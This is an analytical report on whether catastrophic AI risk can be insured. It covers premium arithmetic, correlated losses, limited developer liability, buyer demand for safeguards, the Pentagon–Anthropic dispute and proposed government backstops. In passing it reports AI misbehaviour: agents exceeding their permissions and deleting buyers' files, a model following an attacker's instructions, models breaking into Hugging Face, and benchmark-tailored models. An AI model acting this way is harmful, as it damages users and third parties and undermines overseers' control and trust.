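Two experts whose estimates of p, the chance of disaster, differed by a factor of a hundred would set premiums only 12 per cent apart, so uncertainty about p has less direct effect on the price than people often assume. It can still raise the price through c, the return investors require, because investors who do not know whether their chance of losing everything is 0.01 or 1 per cent will ask for a higher return. Each extra percentage point of return adds $1 billion to the premium.

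By the same arithmetic, the premium does little to reward safety. If the developer halved the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, the expected loss would fall by $50 million, which would reduce the $8 billion premium by only about 0.6 per cent.

The premium would cost a frontier developer about $2 billion a quarter. Anthropic could have paid that in the third quarter of 2026, when it would have taken about 12 per cent of the company's $16.96 billion revenue (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). But the premium would have been about twice Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million, and in the third quarter the company made an operating loss of $567 million.

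Finding the capital would be harder. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record, raised $81.3 billion from investors who hoped to share in the company's growth. An insurer would have to raise more than that for one policy, from investors who could earn 8 per cent at best and might lose everything. Insurers worldwide hold well over $100 billion in capital, but it already backs their existing cover for hurricanes, earthquakes and other losses.

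The assumption that K equals L is severe. Insurers normally hold much less capital than the sum of their policy limits because they do not expect every policyholder to claim in the same year, but that expectation depends on claims being independent of one another.

### One model behind thousands of policies

Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies of $1 billion each instead of one policy of $100 billion. Each policyholder has a 0.1 per cent chance of a total loss in any year, and their losses are independent. The total expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer needs far less capital. With $2 billion it could pay two total losses, and it would face three or more in about one year in 6,600. That capital costs $160 million a year at 8 per cent, so the 100 premiums total $260 million, about a thirtieth of the price of the single large policy.

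If all 100 companies build their products on the same frontier model, and one fault in it can cause losses for every policyholder on the same day, the insurer again needs up to $100 billion. Each company's own risk is as small as before, so an underwriter who examined the companies one at a time might never notice that they could all have losses at once.

Insurers usually reduce correlated losses by spreading their business across regions and industries, since a hurricane in Florida does not damage property in Japan. Si (2026) explains in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry* that this method fails when organizations everywhere run functionally identical AI. The AI systems at a bank in Singapore and a hospital in Ohio could have the same flaw because they were trained on the same compromised data.

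Reinsurance may not help much either. An insurer hit by a local flood can pass part of the cost to a reinsurer, which balances it against good years elsewhere. Leung and colleagues point out that if an upstream model failed, many of a reinsurer's clients could suffer losses at once.

Insurers saw a smaller version of this problem in November 2025, when an outage involving a major technology provider cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Munich Re cited the outage as evidence that relying on a few shared providers is dangerous. Customers notice an outage at once, but a model that kept running while it gave bad answers or followed an attacker's instructions could do damage for weeks before anyone connected the incidents.

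Losses from mass-casualty misuse would be correlated even if only one developer had bought AI cover. A pathogen attack could bring claims under life, health and business-interruption policies in the same months. It could also reduce the value of the shares and bonds that insurers hold to pay those claims. An insurer that excluded AI from its liability policies would still be exposed to these claims and investment losses.

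### Pricing models that outsiders cannot test

An insurer that knew how each model fails could at least avoid insuring too many clients with the same weakness. Gallagher Re argued in its June 2026 report that the industry lacks the tests to do this. Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's global head of cyber security, told Rosanes that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, indicate what a model can do under controlled conditions. Insurers want to know how models fail, how often, and whether the failures would affect many clients at once.

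Benchmark scores also become less informative as developers tailor their models to the tests, because a model can then score well without being more reliable in use. Pocock adds that developers who optimize for the same narrow scores may end up with similar models, which would erase the differences an underwriter wants to price. If the models also came to share weaknesses, losses would become more correlated, and underwriters could no longer use the scores to anticipate this.

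Limited access to some models is a separate obstacle for insurers. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), the report treats restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos as a new category alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary ones. Pocock said that a model nobody can evaluate independently "cannot be meaningfully priced". This is slightly overstated, since insurers can charge extra for uncertainty, as he acknowledges, and might rely on a government institute or auditor with access.

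Pocock expects insurers that lack better evidence to treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. They might then offer the best terms to customers of the largest developers, which would push more companies towards the same few models. Gallagher Re wants evaluators to test systems with realistic inputs and under attack, and to repeat the tests as developers update their models. The broker, which has called AI liability insurance the next major growth frontier, would gain from a larger market.

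The risk can also change faster than insurers reprice it. An insurer typically sets a price for a year, but a developer may replace the model behind a client's product several times before the policy renews. Insurance Journal warns that AI can now find and exploit software flaws faster than organizations can repair them.

Better evaluation would help most with small policies. When an insurer can spread its capital across many independent clients, expected losses make up a large part of the premium, so a more accurate estimate of p changes the price considerably, whereas it hardly changes the price in the $100 billion example. Gallagher Re's proposals could therefore fix the market for insurance against invented refunds and leaked records while leaving catastrophe almost as hard to insure as before.

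### Harm greater than a company's worth

If nobody will insure the largest losses, the developer has to bear them itself, but this gives it a reason to be careful only up to the amount it can pay. Let H be the harm for which a court would hold a developer liable, and W what the developer is worth. Its owners can lose at most W, because shareholders are not personally liable for a company's debts. They therefore weigh the smaller of the two amounts, min(H, W), instead of the full harm H.

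Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by Δp. If the disaster would cause harm H, society should want the developer to take the precaution whenever it costs less than Δp × H. The owners can lose no more than the company's worth, W, so they gain only if the precaution costs less than Δp × min(H, W). When H is larger than W, a developer that serves its owners rejects every precaution that costs between Δp × W and Δp × H. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

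Suppose, for example, that stronger safeguards cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. The safeguards are worth $50 million a year to society (0.05 per cent of $100 billion). They are worth only $5 million a year to the owners of a developer worth $10 billion, because the owners can lose only that $10 billion. If the safeguards cost $20 million a year, the owners would refuse them, even if the disaster were twice as large.

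Insurance can partly correct for safety benefits that a single buyer ignores. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but the homeowner ignores that benefit. An insurer that covers most of the street takes it into account because it would pay for the neighbours' losses too. Similarly, an insurer with thousands of clients on one frontier model would gain more from a safer model than any single client would. The insurer fears that these clients will all suffer losses at once, but that same risk gives it a reason to press the developer for changes. However, the insurer counts only the losses its policies cover, up to their limits, and bankruptcy caps how much it can lose.

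The judgment-proof argument is much weaker for a company worth a trillion dollars. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic, at its offer price of $83 a share, was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding, or about $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue. Its value rose to around $2 trillion on the first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If a disaster did $100 billion of harm, a company worth $1.1 trillion could pay for all of it, so its owners have the full financial reason to avoid the disaster if they expect a court to hold the company liable. The problem returns only when the harm exceeds the company's value. In a $5 trillion disaster, the owners would lose at most $1.1 trillion, about a fifth of the damage.

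Victims of a disaster could not collect Anthropic's market valuation. At the end of September 2026, the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, but it had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, $69.8 billion of it due within 12 months. Victims might have to compete with suppliers and lenders for the money. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so at least one rating agency saw a meaningful chance of default despite the high value of the shares.

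A share price also depends on future profits, which a disaster could destroy. Anthropic acknowledges that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even a competitor's, could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. W could therefore collapse just when victims needed it. A trillion-dollar valuation before an accident can make owners careful, but victims may still go unpaid because their compensation depends on what is left afterwards.

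In October 2025 OpenAI was considering using roughly $60 billion of investors' money to pay large claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. All of that money would not have covered a $100 billion disaster, and OpenAI had raised it for other purposes.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that its insurance might not cover all its potential liabilities. According to the National Law Review, the company had in mind harm from misuse by other people, the models' own behaviour and deployment in high-risk environments. Anthropic also said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. It warned that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*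 reports.

Anthropic's broadest claim was that after a catastrophic incident, there might be "no single insurer" with enough capacity or expertise to provide cover matching the harm, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" would also fall short. More capital alone would not supply the expertise. Anthropic gave no figure in that sentence for the harm or the industry's capacity, so nobody can check the comparison.

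A risk-factor statement is weak evidence of how likely a risk is. American law requires companies to disclose risks when they sell shares to the public, and a company that omits one risks a lawsuit if it later comes true. Lawyers therefore tend to include remote possibilities and to write "may" wherever they can. In the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, says that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Even so, Anthropic's list was long, at 93 pages compared with SpaceX's 38.

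Anthropic's warning to investors that it may be underinsured still deserves some weight. A company with that much money has presumably asked brokers what it can buy, and it has little to gain from giving the warning. Nick Studer of Marsh and George Lewin-Smith of Testudo, who make their living from insurance, also described a shortage of capacity. A list of the limits Anthropic asked for and the answers it received would be better evidence.

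### A bounded first layer

Insurers can be useful while covering only part of a risk. They routinely divide a large client's cover into layers. One insurer might pay the first $100 million of a loss, another the next $400 million, and so on until the client can find no more cover at a price it will accept. A frontier developer could insure its first $500 million of losses and rely on its own funds or a public arrangement, such as a government backstop, for the rest.

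At least some of the risk from frontier AI seems insurable. Bloomberg Law points out that most AI events could be severe without being catastrophic, such as an agent carrying out unauthorized transactions, a cyberattack spreading through a shared vendor or a robotic system injuring workers. If AI caused civilization-scale harm, insurance might hardly matter. Insurers can also limit how much they might have to pay on a layer of coverage. The Geneva Association describes sublimits, which cap the payment for one kind of loss within a policy, and parametric triggers, which pay an agreed sum when a measurable event occurs, whatever the actual damage.

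A bounded layer of insurance also rewards safety better than a huge policy does, because a developer that reduces its risk saves a larger share of its premium. Suppose an insurer adds a $500 million policy to a large and varied business, and therefore needs only $50 million of extra capital. At 8 per cent, that capital costs $4 million a year. If the chance of a loss that uses up the whole policy is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $5 million and the premium is $9 million. A developer that halved the chance would save $2.5 million, or 28 per cent of its premium, compared with 0.6 per cent in the $100 billion example.

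But the insurer would reward precautions against the losses it expects to pay. Suppose the 1 per cent chance is of a severe but ordinary accident, and there is also a 0.1 per cent chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $100 million to the expected loss to society but only $500,000 to the insurer's expected yearly claims, compared with $5 million from ordinary accidents. The insurer would be most interested in measures that prevent both ordinary accidents and catastrophes, such as keeping agents inside a secure test environment.

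The insurer would therefore have a reason to pay for some checking of catastrophic risk, though not much. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an AAL-1 audit, the most limited of their four levels, at $300,000 to $600,000. An audit that led the developer to remove the chance of catastrophe would save the insurer $500,000 a year. If the audit halved that chance, the insurer would save $250,000 a year, which is less than the cheapest audit costs.

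## What buyers asked for and whether they paid to protect third parties

Customers could pay for audits that insurers have too little reason to fund. A bank or government department buying access to a frontier model can ask how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, and can choose another supplier if the answer is poor. Some buyers accept a certificate instead of asking. Others follow written purchasing rules, which show what they consider important enough to require.

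### Questions for suppliers

US federal agencies buy AI under rules from Russell Vought, director of the White House office that oversees them, the Office of Management and Budget. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-22, sets the general rules. A later memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), or M-26-04, covers large language models. It carries out President Trump's executive order against "woke AI", which requires the models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

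M-26-04 requires an agency seeking bids for a language model to request the developer's acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the two principles. An agency that wants more assurance can choose from 12 further items, such as the results of the supplier's bias tests.

Private buyers have similar lists, such as AIUC-1's requirement E006 on investigating a model provider. The table groups the items in all three instruments by main subject.

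| Main subject | M-26-04: information from suppliers | M-25-22: contract policies on privacy, data and intellectual property | AIUC-1 E006: checks on a model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data use | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Security | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reliability | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Bias | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General or other | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | 4 |

Sorting the items takes some judgment, since M-26-04 groups benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty and accuracy into a single item that could go under bias instead of reliability. But no item mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. One item covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but only for bias.

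At least three of the nine general items in M-26-04 could still give an agency information about catastrophic risk. A model card may report tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons, an acceptable use policy may ban such help, and a list of blocked outputs may include it. M-26-04 only requires agencies to judge whether the model is truthful and neutral, but it allows them to use the same information more broadly when they compare bids if they announce this in advance. An agency could therefore favour the supplier with the strongest safeguards against weapons development, but M-26-04 doesn't require it to.

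A supplier can, by contrast, lose its contract over bias. Under M-26-04, agencies should make the bias requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The policy expert Merve Hickok (2026) criticizes M-26-04 for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to only weak scrutiny. An agency could therefore rely on the seller's own tests even for bias, the harm that the government singled out.

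M-25-22 comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk in its definition of high-impact AI, which agencies must try to identify before they buy. The definition includes AI whose output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on human life, public safety or critical infrastructure. A system that decided when to open a dam's gates would qualify. But the definition depends on how the agency will use the system, so it would exclude a chatbot that drafts letters, even if the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

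In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) made M-26-04 mandatory purchasing policy for its own contracting officers and those of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Few buyers have more expertise in weapons of mass destruction, but the policy they had to apply concerned only truthfulness and neutrality, because those are the only subjects M-26-04 covers.

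Businesses also worry mainly about their own use of AI. In a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, 55 per cent named reliability and hallucination as their top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53 per cent pointed to privacy and security, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. But the question was about obstacles to adoption, so respondents had little reason to mention harm to third parties. Asking how much more they would pay for a model less likely to cause a catastrophe would be more informative.

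One private certification, AIUC-1, does address catastrophic misuse. A customer who requires it is indirectly asking about that risk, but the developer's own test report is a sufficient answer.

### A $10 safeguard that costs $500

Economists would expect buyers to neglect catastrophic risk because most of the harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Suppose a frontier model has 10,000 business customers, and a new safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion public harm by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would be worth $10 million a year to society (0.1 per cent of $10 billion). It would cost each customer $500 a year, or $5 million in total, which is half the benefit.

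A customer who would bear a millionth of the harm would lose $10,000 in the disaster. The safeguard is worth 0.1 per cent of that to the customer, or $10 a year, so the customer won't pay $500 for it.

Negotiating together would not help the customers either. All 10,000 of them would bear only 1 per cent of the harm, so the safeguard would be worth $100,000 to the group and cost it $5 million. To break even, they would have to bear half of the harm, or $500,000 each. But most victims of a pandemic or a failed power grid would never have bought the model.

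In general, a buyer who considers only its own interests pays for a safeguard when

Δp × s × H + b > c

where Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of disaster, H is the total harm, s is the buyer's share of it, b is any other benefit to the buyer and c is the cost. In the example, b is zero.

However, this argument is weaker because developers rarely sell safeguards separately. A customer who pays $100,000 a year for a model might not notice another $500 in the price, so a developer that feared a lawsuit or cared about the public could add the safeguard and lose few sales. The argument is stronger for safeguards that customers notice, such as those that make the model refuse their requests, delay its release or give the developer access to their data.

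### Anthropic's 30-day records

Anthropic introduced a safeguard of that kind in June 2026 with Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, for vetted users. It would keep all prompts and responses for 30 days. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, which relays a CNBC report, Anthropic wanted the records to help defend against misuse and "complex and novel" cyberattacks, and promised not to train models on them. Such records are useful because an attacker can split an attack into many innocent-looking requests, and an investigator who sees only one may miss the pattern.

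Most of the benefit would go to the targets of those attacks, while Anthropic's customers would give up some control over their data. Customers told Anthropic that the rule made it difficult to use its most capable models with sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk*, a less established source, reports that the rule applied even to customers whose contracts had promised that Anthropic would keep none of their data. It adds that the day after the launch, Microsoft, which resells Fable 5, told its own employees not to use the model for work.

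Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic had identified its retention policy as a business risk, particularly if other developers agreed to keep no data, and that OpenAI announced such an arrangement in August. Less than a month later, Anthropic said it was replacing the policy with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It began introducing an early version in late November.

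Under the new system, customers must still keep their prompts and responses for 30 days, but can store them on their own servers. Anthropic checks occasionally for signs of cyberattacks. If its software finds a problem, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but Anthropic cannot see the data behind it. This probably works well when an outsider has taken over a customer's account, because the customer will want to investigate. It looks weaker when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker would then receive the alert and hold the evidence.

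This episode is good evidence that a safeguard can cost a developer sales and that competition can push the developer to change it. It is less clear that the customers refused to protect the public, because they objected to losing control of confidential data, which a hospital or a law firm may have a legal duty to protect. They might well have accepted a modest price increase. Anthropic also kept part of the protection. Its staff spent hundreds of hours working with customers on the replacement, which the company provides at no charge.

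How much business Anthropic lost is uncertain, because nobody outside the company can separate the effects of the possible reasons for its slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. thezvi lists the retention rule among those reasons, along with disappointing versions of Anthropic's Opus model, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and perhaps a seasonal dip.

### What the prospectus says about safety and sales

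Anthropic told investors that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if evaluations or monitoring show that the model needs more testing. It warned that such decisions could affect its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also said it could not guarantee that the rest of the industry would adopt similar safety measures, IT Masters Mag reports. A developer that waits while its competitors release their models bears the whole cost of a delay that benefits everyone.

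Too little testing can also cost a developer money. Anthropic warned that harmful misuse could lose it customers and revenue. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes its warning that if it discovered a model's capabilities only after release, it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Customers may therefore take their business elsewhere because a precaution inconveniences them, and later because of an accident that the precaution would have prevented. Which pressure is stronger depends on how likely the accident seems, and a developer can lose sales every week because of its precautions without ever having an accident.

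Like Anthropic's warnings about insurance, these risk factors describe a possible cost without measuring it. They may also understate the company's commitment to safety, since thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety, perhaps so that investors see a normal company.

A very large customer has more influence than the 10,000 small ones in the example. Two business customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic, which says many observers believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft. Either could probably insist on an outside audit. A large customer may also bear more of the harm from a disaster, which would give it more reason to ask for one. But it could use the same influence to demand fewer restrictions, and the reported instruction to Microsoft's staff suggests that confidentiality mattered a great deal to at least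 one large company.

In the quarter after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, according to thezvi, who attributes this to data retention and the practical quality of the models and does not mention customers leaving OpenAI over the breach. This is weak evidence that customers did not strongly prefer safer suppliers, because those with annual contracts could not leave at once and individual departures may not show up in total revenue.

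### When the buyer is a likely victim

Buyers have much more reason to pay for assurance when an unsafe model could hurt them as well as third parties. An agent that exceeds its permissions might delete a buyer's files or attack one of the buyer's suppliers, and the buyer would have to repair the damage and perhaps face a lawsuit.

Suppose that the $500 safeguard also stops some of these accidents. Without it, each customer has a 2 per cent chance a year of suffering $50,000 of damage from an agent's unauthorized actions. The safeguard halves that chance, saving the customer an average of $500 a year, which is b in the formula. Adding the $10 from preventing the public disaster makes the safeguard worth $510 to the customer, slightly more than it costs. When 10,000 companies buy it to protect their own files, the public also receives $10 million of protection.

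A developer can use this by designing safeguards that serve both purposes, such as tighter limits on what an agent can access. But customers will test these limits on the products they buy and in their own offices. OpenAI attributed the July breaches mainly to a model it used only internally, which no customer would have had reason to inspect.

Safeguards against biological misuse offer most buyers much less. An online retailer gains nothing when its shopping assistant refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, and it loses nothing because its customers hardly ever ask. The same safeguard might block a vaccine company's legitimate questions. The company would then have reason to prefer a developer with looser filters, even though it is among the buyers best able to understand the danger. Anthropic tries to reduce this conflict by offering vetted users Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed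 for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A vetted vaccine company can then get its answers without Anthropic giving them to everyone.

Buyers also want a model that will stay available. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. The department later lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies that had built products on Fable 5 lost access however carefully they had used the model. If governments intervene more often because of what models can do, customers will have a commercial reason to ask about dangerous capabilities. But they might choose a less capable model or a second supplier rather than pay for better safeguards.

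### The Pentagon and Anthropic's restrictions

Governments have the best reason of any buyer to count harm to the public. In the $10 billion disaster, a government might pay a fifth of the cost through emergency aid and lost taxes. The safeguard would then be worth $2 million a year to it, far more than the $500 it would pay as one customer. But the official who buys the software usually works for a single agency with its own budget and task, and that agency might gain nothing from a purchase that made the public safer.

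The Pentagon, as a buyer, opposed restrictions that Anthropic wanted on the use of its models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations it sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The talks failed, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 3 March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the company from the Pentagon's supply chain.

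The Pentagon argues that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product will support. According to the government's evidence, Claude had refused to answer questions from one agency's researchers, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic also forbids the use of Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. He said that because the Pentagon's main suppliers make weapons, these terms make Anthropic a risk to all of them. His remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026),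 a repost. The restrictions Michael described are broader than the two assurances Anthropic sought.

Anthropic replies that the Pentagon punished an American company for refusing a contract term and for speaking publicly about AI safety. It argues that Congress wrote the law for hostile suppliers, and that the Secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

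Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The courts reached opposite results, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
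| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| Reason for the Pentagon's action | Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | The judge struck down the designation and issued a permanent injunction | The court upheld the designation by two votes to one |

The appeals court held that FASCSA is broader than the first law and that the Secretary's judgment only had to be reasonable. It did not say that the California judge had misread the first law. It accepted that the Pentagon had failed to follow the required procedure, but considered the error harmless. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA requires malicious intent too.

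Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the petition was still pending two days later. Morse expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

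While the FASCSA order stands, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts. Contractors do not have to remove it until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had already planned to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October. Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has assessed that figure.

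OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts have similar limits. They bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted terms from one supplier close to those it rejected from another. The difference may lie in the exact wording, or in who decides whether a particular operation is allowed.

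In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up a large customer to keep two limits on Claude that would mainly protect people outside the contract. The Pentagon believed that the same limits endangered people in its operations. A government buyer can therefore value human life highly and still want fewer restrictions on a model. The dispute provides little evidence about government demand for outside testing of dangerous capabilities, because neither side was arguing about whether Claude should undergo it.

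The appeals court's reasoning could also affect safeguards unrelated to the two limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use FASCSA against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Safeguards against biological weapons also work by making a model refuse requests, sometimes including those of legitimate researchers. A developer that hopes to sell to the Pentagon now has a commercial reason to loosen such a safeguard, or at least to build a version of its model without it.

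## Proposals to extend insurance to catastrophic risk

Customers had little reason to pay for the safety of outsiders, and no private insurer could cover a $100 billion loss. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would therefore spread such a loss among other developers, taxpayers or investors. Their supporters want to compensate victims and make developers more careful. The second aim is harder to achieve because it depends on who would pay after a disaster and what they could do to prevent one.

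### A private policy, an industry pool and the government

In September 2026 CSIS recommended that Congress prepare a scheme for AI modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after private insurers declined to insure commercial nuclear power on their own. Under the Act, a nuclear operator buys $500 million of private liability insurance for each large plant site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Contributions for the country's roughly 95 reactors could total nearly $16 billion.

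The Act also caps the industry's liability at the combined total of the private insurance and the pool, a little over $16 billion. CSIS describes the federal government as backing both layers. For commercial reactors, that backing is weaker than the description suggests, because the Act commits Congress to consider how to compensate the remaining victims but sets no money aside for them.

CSIS takes rough figures for the AI version from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), which put the damage from an AI catastrophe at about $100 billion. Private insurance would pay about the first $500 million, and an industry pool would pay the next layer, in the low tens of billions. The government would pay only after the industry had, so that insurers and developers would still lose money in a disaster.

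Suppose that five developers form a $20 billion pool, and a model from one of them causes $100 billion of harm.

| Who pays | Nuclear amounts | AI scheme with a $20 billion pool |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Industry pool | $15.8 billion | $20 billion |
| Government, or the victims if it does not pay | $83.7 billion | $79.5 billion |

The pool costs little in a normal year because members pay only after a disaster. An insurer holding $20 billion from investors who wanted an 8 per cent return would have to charge $1.6 billion a year. But the pool has to collect its money from AI companies just after an AI disaster, when each of the five members would owe $4 billion. Anthropic had enough cash in September 2026 to pay that. A smaller developer might go bankrupt, leaving few other members to cover its share.

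Congress chose a different structure for terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 11, as Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain. Certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and pay claims up to a deductible based on their premiums. Above a threshold, the government pays most of the remaining losses. If total losses stay below limits set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial insurance. According to CSIS, the July report warns that this arrangement works in practice as a subsidy and cites evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking. The surcharges do little to prevent that because careful and careless policyholders both pay them.

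Any backstop also needs a precise definition of the disaster it covers. CSIS cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers relied on an exclusion for acts of war, and the case did not settle until January 2024. An AI law would have to specify the kind of model failure it covers, the size of loss that counts and the official who certifies the event. A pathogen attack would be a difficult case, because the official might have to decide how much the model had helped before anyone received government money.

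CSIS wants Congress to collect data on AI incidents before it authorizes the backstop. It also argues that if private insurance develops well, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. This argument overlooks that developers and their investors could take more risk once they knew the government would pay for the worst losses.

### The subsidy in a liability cap

A liability cap creates moral hazard even if the company never receives any public money.

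A precaution that halved the 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster would be worth $50 million a year to society, and a trillion-dollar developer that expected to pay for all the harm would gain the whole amount. If Congress copied the nuclear cap along with the pool, the gain would be divided as follows:

| Who gains from the precaution | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| The developer, from a smaller expected pool payment and a lower insurance premium | $2.25 million |
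| The other four developers | $8 million |
| The government or the victims | $39.75 million |

The developer would now refuse the precaution if it cost more than $2.25 million. The scheme could therefore make the richest developers less careful, even though it gave victims a more reliable source of money.

The cap is also valuable to the industry. If the yearly chance of a loss that reaches the full liability is 0.1 per cent, relief from the last $79.5 billion is worth $79.5 million a year in expected losses alone. Private investors who wanted an 8 per cent return on their capital would charge about $6.4 billion a year to take on the same liability. Congress gave nuclear operators such help in 1957 because it wanted companies to build reactors and they could not get enough insurance. Frontier AI companies had no trouble attracting investors in 2026, so the case for subsidising them is weaker.

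The government could provide a backstop without capping developers' liability. It could pay victims quickly and then recover as much of the money as the developer could pay. It could also charge each developer a yearly fee based on an outside audit. Both changes would preserve more of the incentive to be careful, but developers would like the scheme less.

The pool does give the other four developers a reason to insist on the precaution, because they would save $8 million a year if their competitor took it. They also employ people who can judge whether a safeguard works, which few insurers do.

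### Catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that developers use catastrophe bonds, which already help insurers pay for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put up the money before a disaster, instead of developers having to find it afterwards.

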